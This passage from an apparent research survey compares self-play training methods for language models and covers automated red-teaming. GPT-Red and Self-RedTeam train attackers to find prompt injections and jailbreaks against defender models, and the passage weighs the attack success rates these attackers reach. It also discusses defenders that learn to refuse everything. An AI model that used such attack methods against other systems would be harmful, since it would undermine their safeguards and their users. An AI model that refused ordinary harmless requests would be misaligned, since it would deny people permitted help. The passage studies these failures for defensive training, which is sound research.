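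The best evidence for keeping the proposer's target fixed comes from swapping solvers. The proposer's questions calibrated to the 4-billion-parameter model raised the 8-billion-parameter model's mathematics score from 63.3% to 70.9%, while questions calibrated to the larger model raised it to 71.1%. A proposer evidently doesn't need to match its questions very closely to the solver being trained, at least for one pass through the questions.

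However, none of the reported ablations, which remove one part of DARC at a time, scores the proposer against a solver that is still changing. Replacing the trained proposer with a general-purpose model lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's scores by 1.2 points in mathematics and 1.4 in general reasoning. Replacing the document-based answer key with an ordinary majority vote lowered them by 1.7 and 0.5 points. Better answer keys may therefore contribute as much to DARC's success as its trained proposer, and neither ablation isolates the effect of the fixed target.

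### The return of the preset curriculum

DARC gets its stability by bringing back a preset curriculum. Designers choose the three difficulty levels, the number of questions at each and the order in which the solver sees them. The solver learned faster with the questions in order, reaching a validation reward of 0.7 in 24 steps, compared with 32 when the same questions were shuffled.

The levels describe difficulty for the original solver, so they become outdated as the solver improves. In the toy model, a question that the original solver gets right 20% of the time has a difficulty of about 1.4. If its ability rises by 3, the solver gets that question right 83% of the time, and the proposer has never learned to write harder ones. Designers could retrain the proposer against the improved solver, but repeating this would bring back R-Zero's alternating rounds, with an even longer gap between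 measurements.

### What happens when only one player learns

In Search Self-play, freezing one player hurt the other, even though it gave the other a fixed target. This suggests that moving targets were not the main obstacle. Lu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in both roles or in only one. The table shows its average accuracy on three sets of general questions, on four sets that require several search steps, and on all seven sets.

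| Roles trained | General | Multi-step | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 48.2% | 36.5% | 41.5% |
| Solver only | 53.3% | 37.4% | 44.2% |
| Proposer only | 57.3% | 30.0% | 41.7% |
| Both | 60.0% | 41.6% | 49.5% |

Training only the proposer improved the model's answers to general questions, probably because writing questions also gave it practice in using the search engine, but made it worse at questions that need several steps. When both roles learned, the solver's reward in the game rose and later dipped slightly, while its accuracy on held-out questions did not fall. This suggests that the proposer was catching up with a stronger solver, as it should when training works.

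This experiment doesn't test DARC's remedy, though, because its frozen proposer was the original, untrained model. DARC first trains its proposer to write questions at three levels. Lack of training alone may make a proposer a poor teacher.

Freezing the proposer also hurt the solvers in PasoDoble, a system with separate proposer and solver models. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested six solvers with between half a billion and 4 billion parameters, and every solver's average mathematics score fell, by 1.1 to 4.4 points, when the proposer was frozen. *MARSHAL* (2025) found a similar problem in strategy games, where models trained against fixed expert opponents overfitted and did much worse at games they hadn't trained on.

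PasoDoble also compares two update schedules. In one, both players update together, and in the other, each trains for several steps while its opponent stays frozen. Averaged over the six models, the solver scored 30.8% with simultaneous updates and 30.3% with alternating ones. Alternating updates made rewards steadier during training, but this made little difference to the final scores.

PasoDoble attributes R-Zero's early plateau to training the players too separately, while Fan and colleagues attribute it to coupling them too tightly. Both are partly right, because R-Zero's proposer depends on the solver's results, but during each block those results come from a frozen copy. One fix is to remove the dependence, as DARC does. Another is to update the copy more often.

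### Freezing only the solver that scores the questions

*Skill Self-Play* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published test of a fixed target. Its proposer writes tasks in which the solver has to call the right software function with the right inputs. The proposer draws on a library of "skills", each a reusable package of instructions, examples and automatic checks for one kind of task. It earns nothing for a task that fails the validity filter. For a valid task, it earns R-Zero's reward, which is based on the solver's success rate. Each round has five proposer steps and 15 solver steps, the same as in R-Zero, judging by R-Zero's totals.

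The model, which has 4 billion parameters, averaged 60.2% before training. The table shows its average after training with different parts frozen.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything updates | 66.7% |
| Frozen proposer | 64.6% |
| Frozen copy of the solver scores the tasks | 63.7% |
| Both frozen | 63.5% |

In the third version, the solver still learns, but the proposer's reward comes from the original solver. This keeps the measure of difficulty fixed, but the result was 3 points worse, and slightly worse than not training the proposer at all. An outdated measure of difficulty therefore seems to have done more harm here than a changing one.

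But the frozen copy also helped determine which tasks were valid, and its scores determined which tasks the solver trained on. With a target of one half, the selected tasks continued to be of medium difficulty for the original model, which would be easy for the improved solver. DARC avoids part of this problem by also including questions that the original model solves only 20% of the time. The experiment is good evidence against freezing the scoring solver in an otherwise unchanged system, but weaker evidence against DARC, which adds a schedule to compensate.

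### Hints that never change

In Seirênes, the adversary adds misleading hints to fixed problems. To test whether the adversary needs to keep learning, Zhang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter solver on hints written in advance, either by the same model before training or by the much stronger Gemini 3 Flash. Both fixed sets of hints led to higher accuracy than ordinary training without hints, but hints from an adversary that kept learning led to the highest accuracy.

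To see why, Zhang and colleagues counted strong-attack steps, training steps at which the hints lowered the solver's average success rate by more than 5 percentage points.

| Source of hints | Steps 1–103 | Steps 104–206 | Longest run of strong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, fixed | 8.7% | 3.9% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fixed | 3.9% | 1.0% | 1 |
| Evolving adversary | 18.4% | 20.4% | 11 |

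The fixed hints lost much of their effect as the solver learned, while the evolving hints kept theirs. The decline is less certain than the percentages make it look, because the counts are small. Strong steps fell from nine to four for the model's own hints and from four to one for Gemini's. The difference in overall strength is clearer. The evolving adversary had 40 strong steps, compared with 13 for the model's own fixed hints and five for Gemini's. Gemini's hints had the fewest, so fitting the hints to this particular solver seems to have mattered more than the strength of the model that wrote them.

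The experiment shows the harm done when an adversary stops adapting. It also shows that enough of the adversary's updates were in the right direction for it to keep up with the solver, but not that all of them were.

### Why the results disagree

Joint training worked in systems that differ from R-Zero in several ways at once. R-Zero takes its answers from majority votes, while Search Self-play, SPICE and Seirênes don't. Search Self-play and Seirênes also guard against invalid questions, which R-Zero's filter tends to favor.

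The methods also differ in the size of their updates. Search Self-play and SPICE measure the solver and update both roles at every training step. Seirênes discards results that are more than three updates old. In R-Zero, the solver appears to change for 15 steps before the proposer measures it again, which gives the reversal in the theorem more opportunity to occur.

*Skill Self-Play* helps to separate these explanations because it uses R-Zero's reward, and apparently its step counts, but checks tasks much more strictly. If long gaps between measurements were enough to cause serious trouble, this system should have had trouble too, but it did best when both players kept learning. R-Zero's trouble therefore more likely came from its answer keys and filter than from those gaps, although the two systems also train on different kinds of tasks.

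*Dr. Zero* (2026) describes search agents whose solvers peaked within about 50 steps of alternating training and gained little or nothing in later rounds. Either a moving target or a proposer that had run out of useful questions could have caused this early plateau.

A better test would keep the documents, filter and amount of training the same and vary two things. One is how often the latest solver replaces the one that scores the proposer's questions: every step, every 15 steps or never. The other is whether the answer key comes from a majority vote or is known to be correct. If the swings happen because the solver keeps changing while an older version scores the questions, more frequent replacement should reduce them with either answer key. If bad answer keys cause the swings, correct ones should remove them even when the scoring solver is 15 steps out of date.

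Researchers could also look for the reversal directly, with little extra work, by rescoring the proposer's latest questions after each solver update and counting how many advantages had changed sign. They would also have to score the questions twice with the old solver, to measure how many signs change from sampling noise alone. If the new solver produced few sign changes beyond that number, the reversal in the theorem would be rare, and designers would have little reason to give up a proposer that adapts.

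## Repetitive attacks, and one model playing both sides

An adversary can keep pace with the defender and still train it poorly. In diversity collapse, the adversary keeps winning but uses only one kind of attack, so the defender gets no practice against the others. For example, the learned curriculum for Countdown ended up choosing the same hard setting every time. In drift, the adversary's questions gradually stop resembling the ones the defender is supposed to handle, as happened with the long "A or B or C" theorems in Bailey and colleagues' Lean experiment.

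### What a balanced win rate can hide

Suppose an adversary knows two kinds of attack, which succeed 60% and 50% of the time against the current defender. If it uses the first with probability p, its expected reward is

0.6p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.1p

This is highest at p = 1, so training pushes the adversary to use the stronger attack every time, even though the other works nearly as well. This continues until the defender learns to resist the stronger attack. The adversary may then switch to the other one, which is how cycling starts.

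The effective number of attack kinds, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), measures this narrowing, where pᵢ is the share of attacks of kind i. An adversary that uses ten kinds equally often has an effective number of 10. One that uses a single kind 91% of the time and each of the other nine 1% of the time has an effective number of 1.6. If the defender resists every kind half the time, both adversaries win half the time, and a difficulty-band reward scores them equally. The win rate also doesn't depend on whether the attacks are realistic, so it can miss drift toward unrealistic ones.

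### One defender or many

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes the largest published example of adversarial self-play for safety. OpenAI trained a language model to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that another model reads. The attacker can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack. It earns a reward if that attack is valid and succeeds, and an invalid attack earns 0.

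In preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often narrowed to a small class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a fixed defender. These attackers did well mainly against that defender, did worse against others, and were more likely to narrow in this way. The paper reports both findings only in words, without a measure of variety or the number of runs.

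Adding more defenders kept the attacks varied, perhaps because it rewarded the attacker for matching its attack to the defender. Suppose attack A beats defender 1 in 80% of attempts and defender 2 in 10%, while attack B does the reverse. An attacker that meets both defenders equally often wins 45% of the time if it always uses A, but 80% if it works out which defender it faces and uses the better attack. This incentive disappears if a single attack beats every defender, so the defenders need different weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues accordingly recommend including models that are very robust to different types of attack.

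They tested this by training an early attacker against nine frozen defenders, then trying the attacks that had worked on each defender against the other eight. A chart of the results shows that the attacks often failed to transfer, so the attacker had learned to fit its attacks to its opponent. But the chart doesn't include an attacker trained against only one defender for comparison, so it doesn't show how much variety the extra defenders added.

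The evidence against cycling is better. In one large run, the attacker's success rate against a particular defender repeatedly rose and fell as the defender learned to resist one approach and the attacker found another. But when Wallace and colleagues tested saved attackers against saved defenders on one type of task, later attackers did better against nearly every version of the defender, old or new, so the attacker was gaining skill despite these swings.

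*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) introduced Self-RedTeam, a smaller system in which one model plays both attacker and defender. As with the larger system, self-play produced more varied attacks than training an attacker alone. From 1,000 different starting prompts, the attacker trained alone converged on a few dominant themes, while the self-play attacker's output stayed spread out.

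### Why the defender must also finish its task

A defender rewarded only for resisting attacks can win by refusing everything. In GPT-Red, the defender must also complete the task it was working on when the attack arrived. If it resists the attack by stopping work, it fails the task. Both players can therefore fail in the same round, so the game is not zero-sum.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) gets a similar effect by mixing in harmless requests. On an attack, the defender earns 1 − A, where A is the attacker's score. On a harmless request, it earns a helpfulness score. Suppose half of the requests are harmless and refusing one earns 0. A defender that refuses everything averages 0.5, while one that resists 80% of attacks and helps with 90% of harmless requests averages 0.85. If every request were an attack, the defender that refuses everything would average 1 and the other would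 average 0.8.

The two designs test slightly different skills. A defender trained on separate requests learns to tell harmful ones from harmless ones. In GPT-Red, the attack arrives together with a legitimate task, so the defender has to ignore the attack and carry on with the task.

### New wording, same skill

A proposer can also repeat itself while appearing varied. R-Zero penalizes a question according to the share of its batch with similar wording. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies two gaps in this penalty. It ignores questions from earlier rounds, so the proposer can reuse them without penalty. It also compares only wording, so a puzzle about chickens and rabbits counts as different from one about cars and motorcycles, even if both require the same pair of equations.

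GPT-4o checked for duplicates by comparing new questions with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds. In R-Zero, the share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%, while the penalty for similar wording fell. The average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter solver peaked at 49.1% after three rounds and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, almost back to its starting level of 42.6%.

R-Diverse changes how the system measures similarity. A coding model first turns each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names, and a second model converts the program into a list of numbers. Questions with the same solution method should end up with similar lists. The system stores the lists from all earlier rounds and gives each new question the penalty

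½ · max(0, M − 0.5) + ½ · max(0, A − 0.25)

where M is its similarity to the closest stored question and A is its average similarity to all of them. For example, if M is 0.9 and A is 0.35, the penalty is 0.25. The difficulty reward can't exceed 0.5 in this version, so the penalty takes away at least half of it. R-Diverse also applies the new measure within each batch and fills 30% of the solver's training set with old questions.

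With these changes, the share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%, and the solver's score rose in every round, reaching 52.6% after five. The final score was 49.6% without the stored questions, and 50.5% with them but with the old comparison of wording.

The duplicate percentages are high partly because the judge was instructed to count any two problems with the same core technique as duplicates and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. The store also grows every round, which makes a close match easier to find and may explain some of R-Zero's rise. R-Diverse's share fell despite this, but its proposer trained against the same similarity measure that selected the three questions for the judge, so it may have learned to produce some duplicates that the measure misses.

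The solve rates would not have revealed the repetition, because they were close to one half in both systems even though one repeated itself much more than the other. In R-Diverse, each round's solver got between 47% and 50.5% of the next proposer's questions right. In Fan and colleagues' rerun of R-Zero, the solver averaged about 44% on questions from its own round.

Repetition probably isn't the only cause of R-Zero's decline, because fewer of its questions were valid in later rounds. Li, He and colleagues kept R-Zero's majority-vote answers and still got five rounds of improvement, which suggests that variety itself matters. They did not measure validity, though, so the more varied questions may also have been valid more often.

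### Bugs that programmers wouldn't write

The clearest example of drift comes from a game in which one 7-billion-parameter model plants bugs in working programs as the proposer, then repairs them as the solver. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) gave the proposer a reward of 1 for a bug that the solver repaired in one to three of four attempts, −0.2 for one it always or never repaired, and −1 for an invalid bug.

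Both sides improved by the usual measures. Later proposers wrote bugs that were harder for a fixed solver, and later solvers repaired more bugs from a fixed proposer. But when Choi and colleagues tested the solver on bugs from more realistic sources, its success rate rose early and later fell, most sharply for bugs that people had written or edited. Automated tests can show that a program is broken, but not whether the bug is one a programmer would be likely to write.

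Their remedy, Anchored Self-Play, uses a reference set of 900 realistic bugs. The proposer earns a small extra reward when its change to the program resembles the five closest changes in the set. The solver also trains on some of the reference bugs. The table shows repair rates on 127 held-out programming tasks, with bugs from four sources.

| Source of the bug | No training | Solver only | Self-play | Anchored Self-Play |
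|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 58.3% | 58.3% | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| Model's bug, edited by people | 30.8% | 30.7% | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen-7B's own errors | 7.1% | 10.2% | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b's own errors | 7.0% | 12.6% | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| Average | 25.8% | 27.9% | 29.1% | 36.1% |

Choi and colleagues used separate validation tasks to choose which saved version to test, so the self-play model in the table still beats the untrained one on human-written bugs, and the late loss appears only in the training curves. Anchoring gained 1.3 points on human-written bugs, or fewer than two of the 127 tasks, and helped mostly with errors made by language models. With a different starting model, self-play lowered the repair rate on human-written bugs from 51.6% to 50.8%, while Anchored Self-Play raised it to 58.3%.

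The two uses of the reference set worked much better together than separately. Adding reference bugs to the solver's training raised the average from 29.1% to 29.5%, the similarity reward alone raised it to 30.9%, and using both raised it to 36.1%.

The reference bugs came from the same four sources as the test, which favors the anchored model. On DebugBench, a separate collection of Python bugs, the anchored model repaired 60.3%, compared with 58.7% for self-play and 55.0% for the untrained model. Using only human-written bugs as the reference gave the best result on human-written bugs, 67.5%, but a lower overall average. Designers therefore have to decide what counts as realistic, much as they choose the target problems in *CompassPlay*.

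Another way to prevent drift is to restrict the proposer. Choi and colleagues list Self-play SWE-RL among systems that limit bugs to certain types, such as deleted code or changes based on a project's history. They note that these limits also reduce the variety and supply of bugs. The theoretical warning in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* shows how narrow an unrestricted proposer could become. If it discovered tests that pass at random, it would have no reason to write any other kind of bug.

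### The argument against sharing weights

Many self-play systems use one set of weights for both roles, which saves memory and keeps the players at a similar level. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, argue that this weakens the contest. The group, from King's College London, Oxford and other institutions, analyzes a zero-sum game based on Self-RedTeam. The attacker writes a prompt, the defender replies, and the defender's reward r follows three rules:

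- An unsafe reply earns −1.
- A safe reply earns 0 or more.
- A refusal always earns exactly 0.

The defender earns a reward r, and the attacker earns −r. Always refusing can be part of a Nash equilibrium in this game. Suppose the attacker sends only malicious prompts, for which no reply earns the defender more than 0. A defender that always refuses can't do better, and the attacker earns 0 whatever it sends. An ideal defender, which refuses malicious prompts and answers harmless ones well, is also at equilibrium with this attacker. The two defenders earn the same reward because they differ only on harmless prompts, which the attacker never sends. Reaching an equilibrium therefore doesn't show that the defender is useful.

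This result depends on the type of equilibrium and applies whether or not the players share weights. *MAGIC* (2026) trains separate attacker and defender models. Its equilibrium requires the defender to give the best reply to every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. Always refusing fails this requirement if even one harmless prompt has a reply worth more than 0. In training, though, the defender learns about harmless prompts only if it receives some.

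Half of Self-RedTeam's starting prompts are harmless, and the defender earns reward for answering them. La Malfa and colleagues leave the starting prompts out of their analysis, but as long as the attacker keeps those requests harmless, always refusing isn't the defender's best strategy. In their own tests, Self-RedTeam models answered between 88.8% and 96.8% of harmless requests, 1.6 to 2.8 points fewer than before training. This is a small shift toward refusal, as predicted, but not a collapse into always refusing.

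The second argument is that when both roles share weights, each training update to one role also affects the other. When an attack succeeds, training makes the attack more likely and the unsafe reply less likely, and when it fails, training makes the attack less likely and the safe reply more likely. La Malfa and colleagues predict that the model will avoid prompts it already handles and settle into agreement with itself, without discovering stronger attacks.

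To see when this would happen, let g_A be the gradient that improves the attacker's prompts and g_D the gradient that improves the defender's replies. A small defender update of size η changes the attacker's expected reward by approximately

η · (⟨g_A, g_D⟩ − |g_D|²)

The second term is the effect of facing a better defender, which would exist even with separate weights. The first term is the effect of sharing weights. The defender's update also makes the model a worse attacker if the inner product is negative, and a better one if it is positive. The sign has to be measured because the mathematics doesn't determine it. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) compared the two gradients in a shared model and reports that they conflict. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) takes the opposite view of the same tension, arguing that rewarding one model for both roles forces it to balance creative attacks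 with safe replies.

### Shared weights compared with separate adapters

La Malfa and colleagues propose freezing the original model and training two adapters (small sets of additional weights), one for each role. Each adapter increases the model's parameter count by about 1% to 3%. They compared this method with Self-RedTeam, which updates the whole model. The table shows the average over the five safety tests that measure how often attacks succeed, so lower is better.

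| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Self-RedTeam, shared weights | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.4% | 38.7% | 25.4% |
| 7 billion | 41.3% | 29.7% | 29.5% |
| 14 billion | 35.5% | 26.1% | 28.0% |

Separate adapters were much better for the smallest model, about equal for the middle one and slightly worse for the largest. This suggests that sharing doesn't always weaken the defender. Larger models may have enough capacity to keep the roles separate, but three sizes from one model family are too few to establish this. The results for harmless requests are harder to interpret because the paper gives two different figures for the 7-billion-parameter model with separate adapters, 88.4% and 91.5%.

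The attackers differed more clearly. La Malfa and colleagues tested each trained attacker on 100 harmful requests against the original model of the same size. At 3 billion parameters, the shared-weights attacker succeeded 18% of the time and the separate-adapter attacker 35%. At 7 billion, the rates were 9% and 24%. When each method's attacker faced the other method's defender, the shared-weights attackers succeeded 6% of the time at both sizes, while the separate-adapter attackers succeeded 17% of the time at 3 billion and 18% at 7 billion. The shared-weights attackers also repeated phrases more at all three sizes, although the two methods' attacks were about equally varied by a measure of meaning.

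These results fit the theory, but separate adapters differ from full training in two ways, because they keep the roles apart and also leave the original model intact. Full training lowered the smallest model's average on reasoning tests from 74.5% to 67.1%, while the adapter version scored 73.8%. A model damaged in this way would probably be worse at both attacking and defending, even with separate weights for each role. Training a single adapter for both roles on the same frozen model would isolate the effect of sharing weights. Some runs with separate adapters still collapsed into nonsense, such as long rows of exclamation marks.

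### Narrowing and drift without shared weights

Both failures can also occur without shared weights. R-Zero's proposer and solver start as copies of one model and then train separately, yet the proposer's questions became more repetitive. When Choi and colleagues gave the proposer and solver separate weights, the drift remained. Ordinary self-play averaged 20.9% with shared weights and 19.6% with separate ones, while Anchored Self-Play averaged 35.5% and 34.8%, so neither method did better with separate weights. Both ordinary self-play figures are far below the 29.1% in the main results, and Choi and colleagues don't explain why.

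Using one model for both roles doesn't prevent improvement either. Seirênes does this and gained 7 to 10 points in mathematics. Language Self-Play also uses one model, and Kuba and colleagues found that it could degenerate into nonsense. They kept the shared weights and fixed this by adding a quality reward, based on the model's own rating of each exchange, to both players' rewards. Both players then benefit from sensible questions and answers, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

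PasoDoble trains two separate models, but its comparison with a frozen proposer doesn't show that separate models work better than a single shared one. Of the experiments here, only the one by Choi and colleagues compares shared and separate weights without also changing the training method.

The effect of sharing weights between roles probably depends on how much the roles have in common. In mathematics, writing a misleading step and noticing one require much of the same knowledge, so training one role may help the other. In red teaming, the attacker must pursue harmful goals that the defender must refuse, so shared weights have to support both behaviors. The case for separate weights is therefore strongest in safety training, especially for small models.
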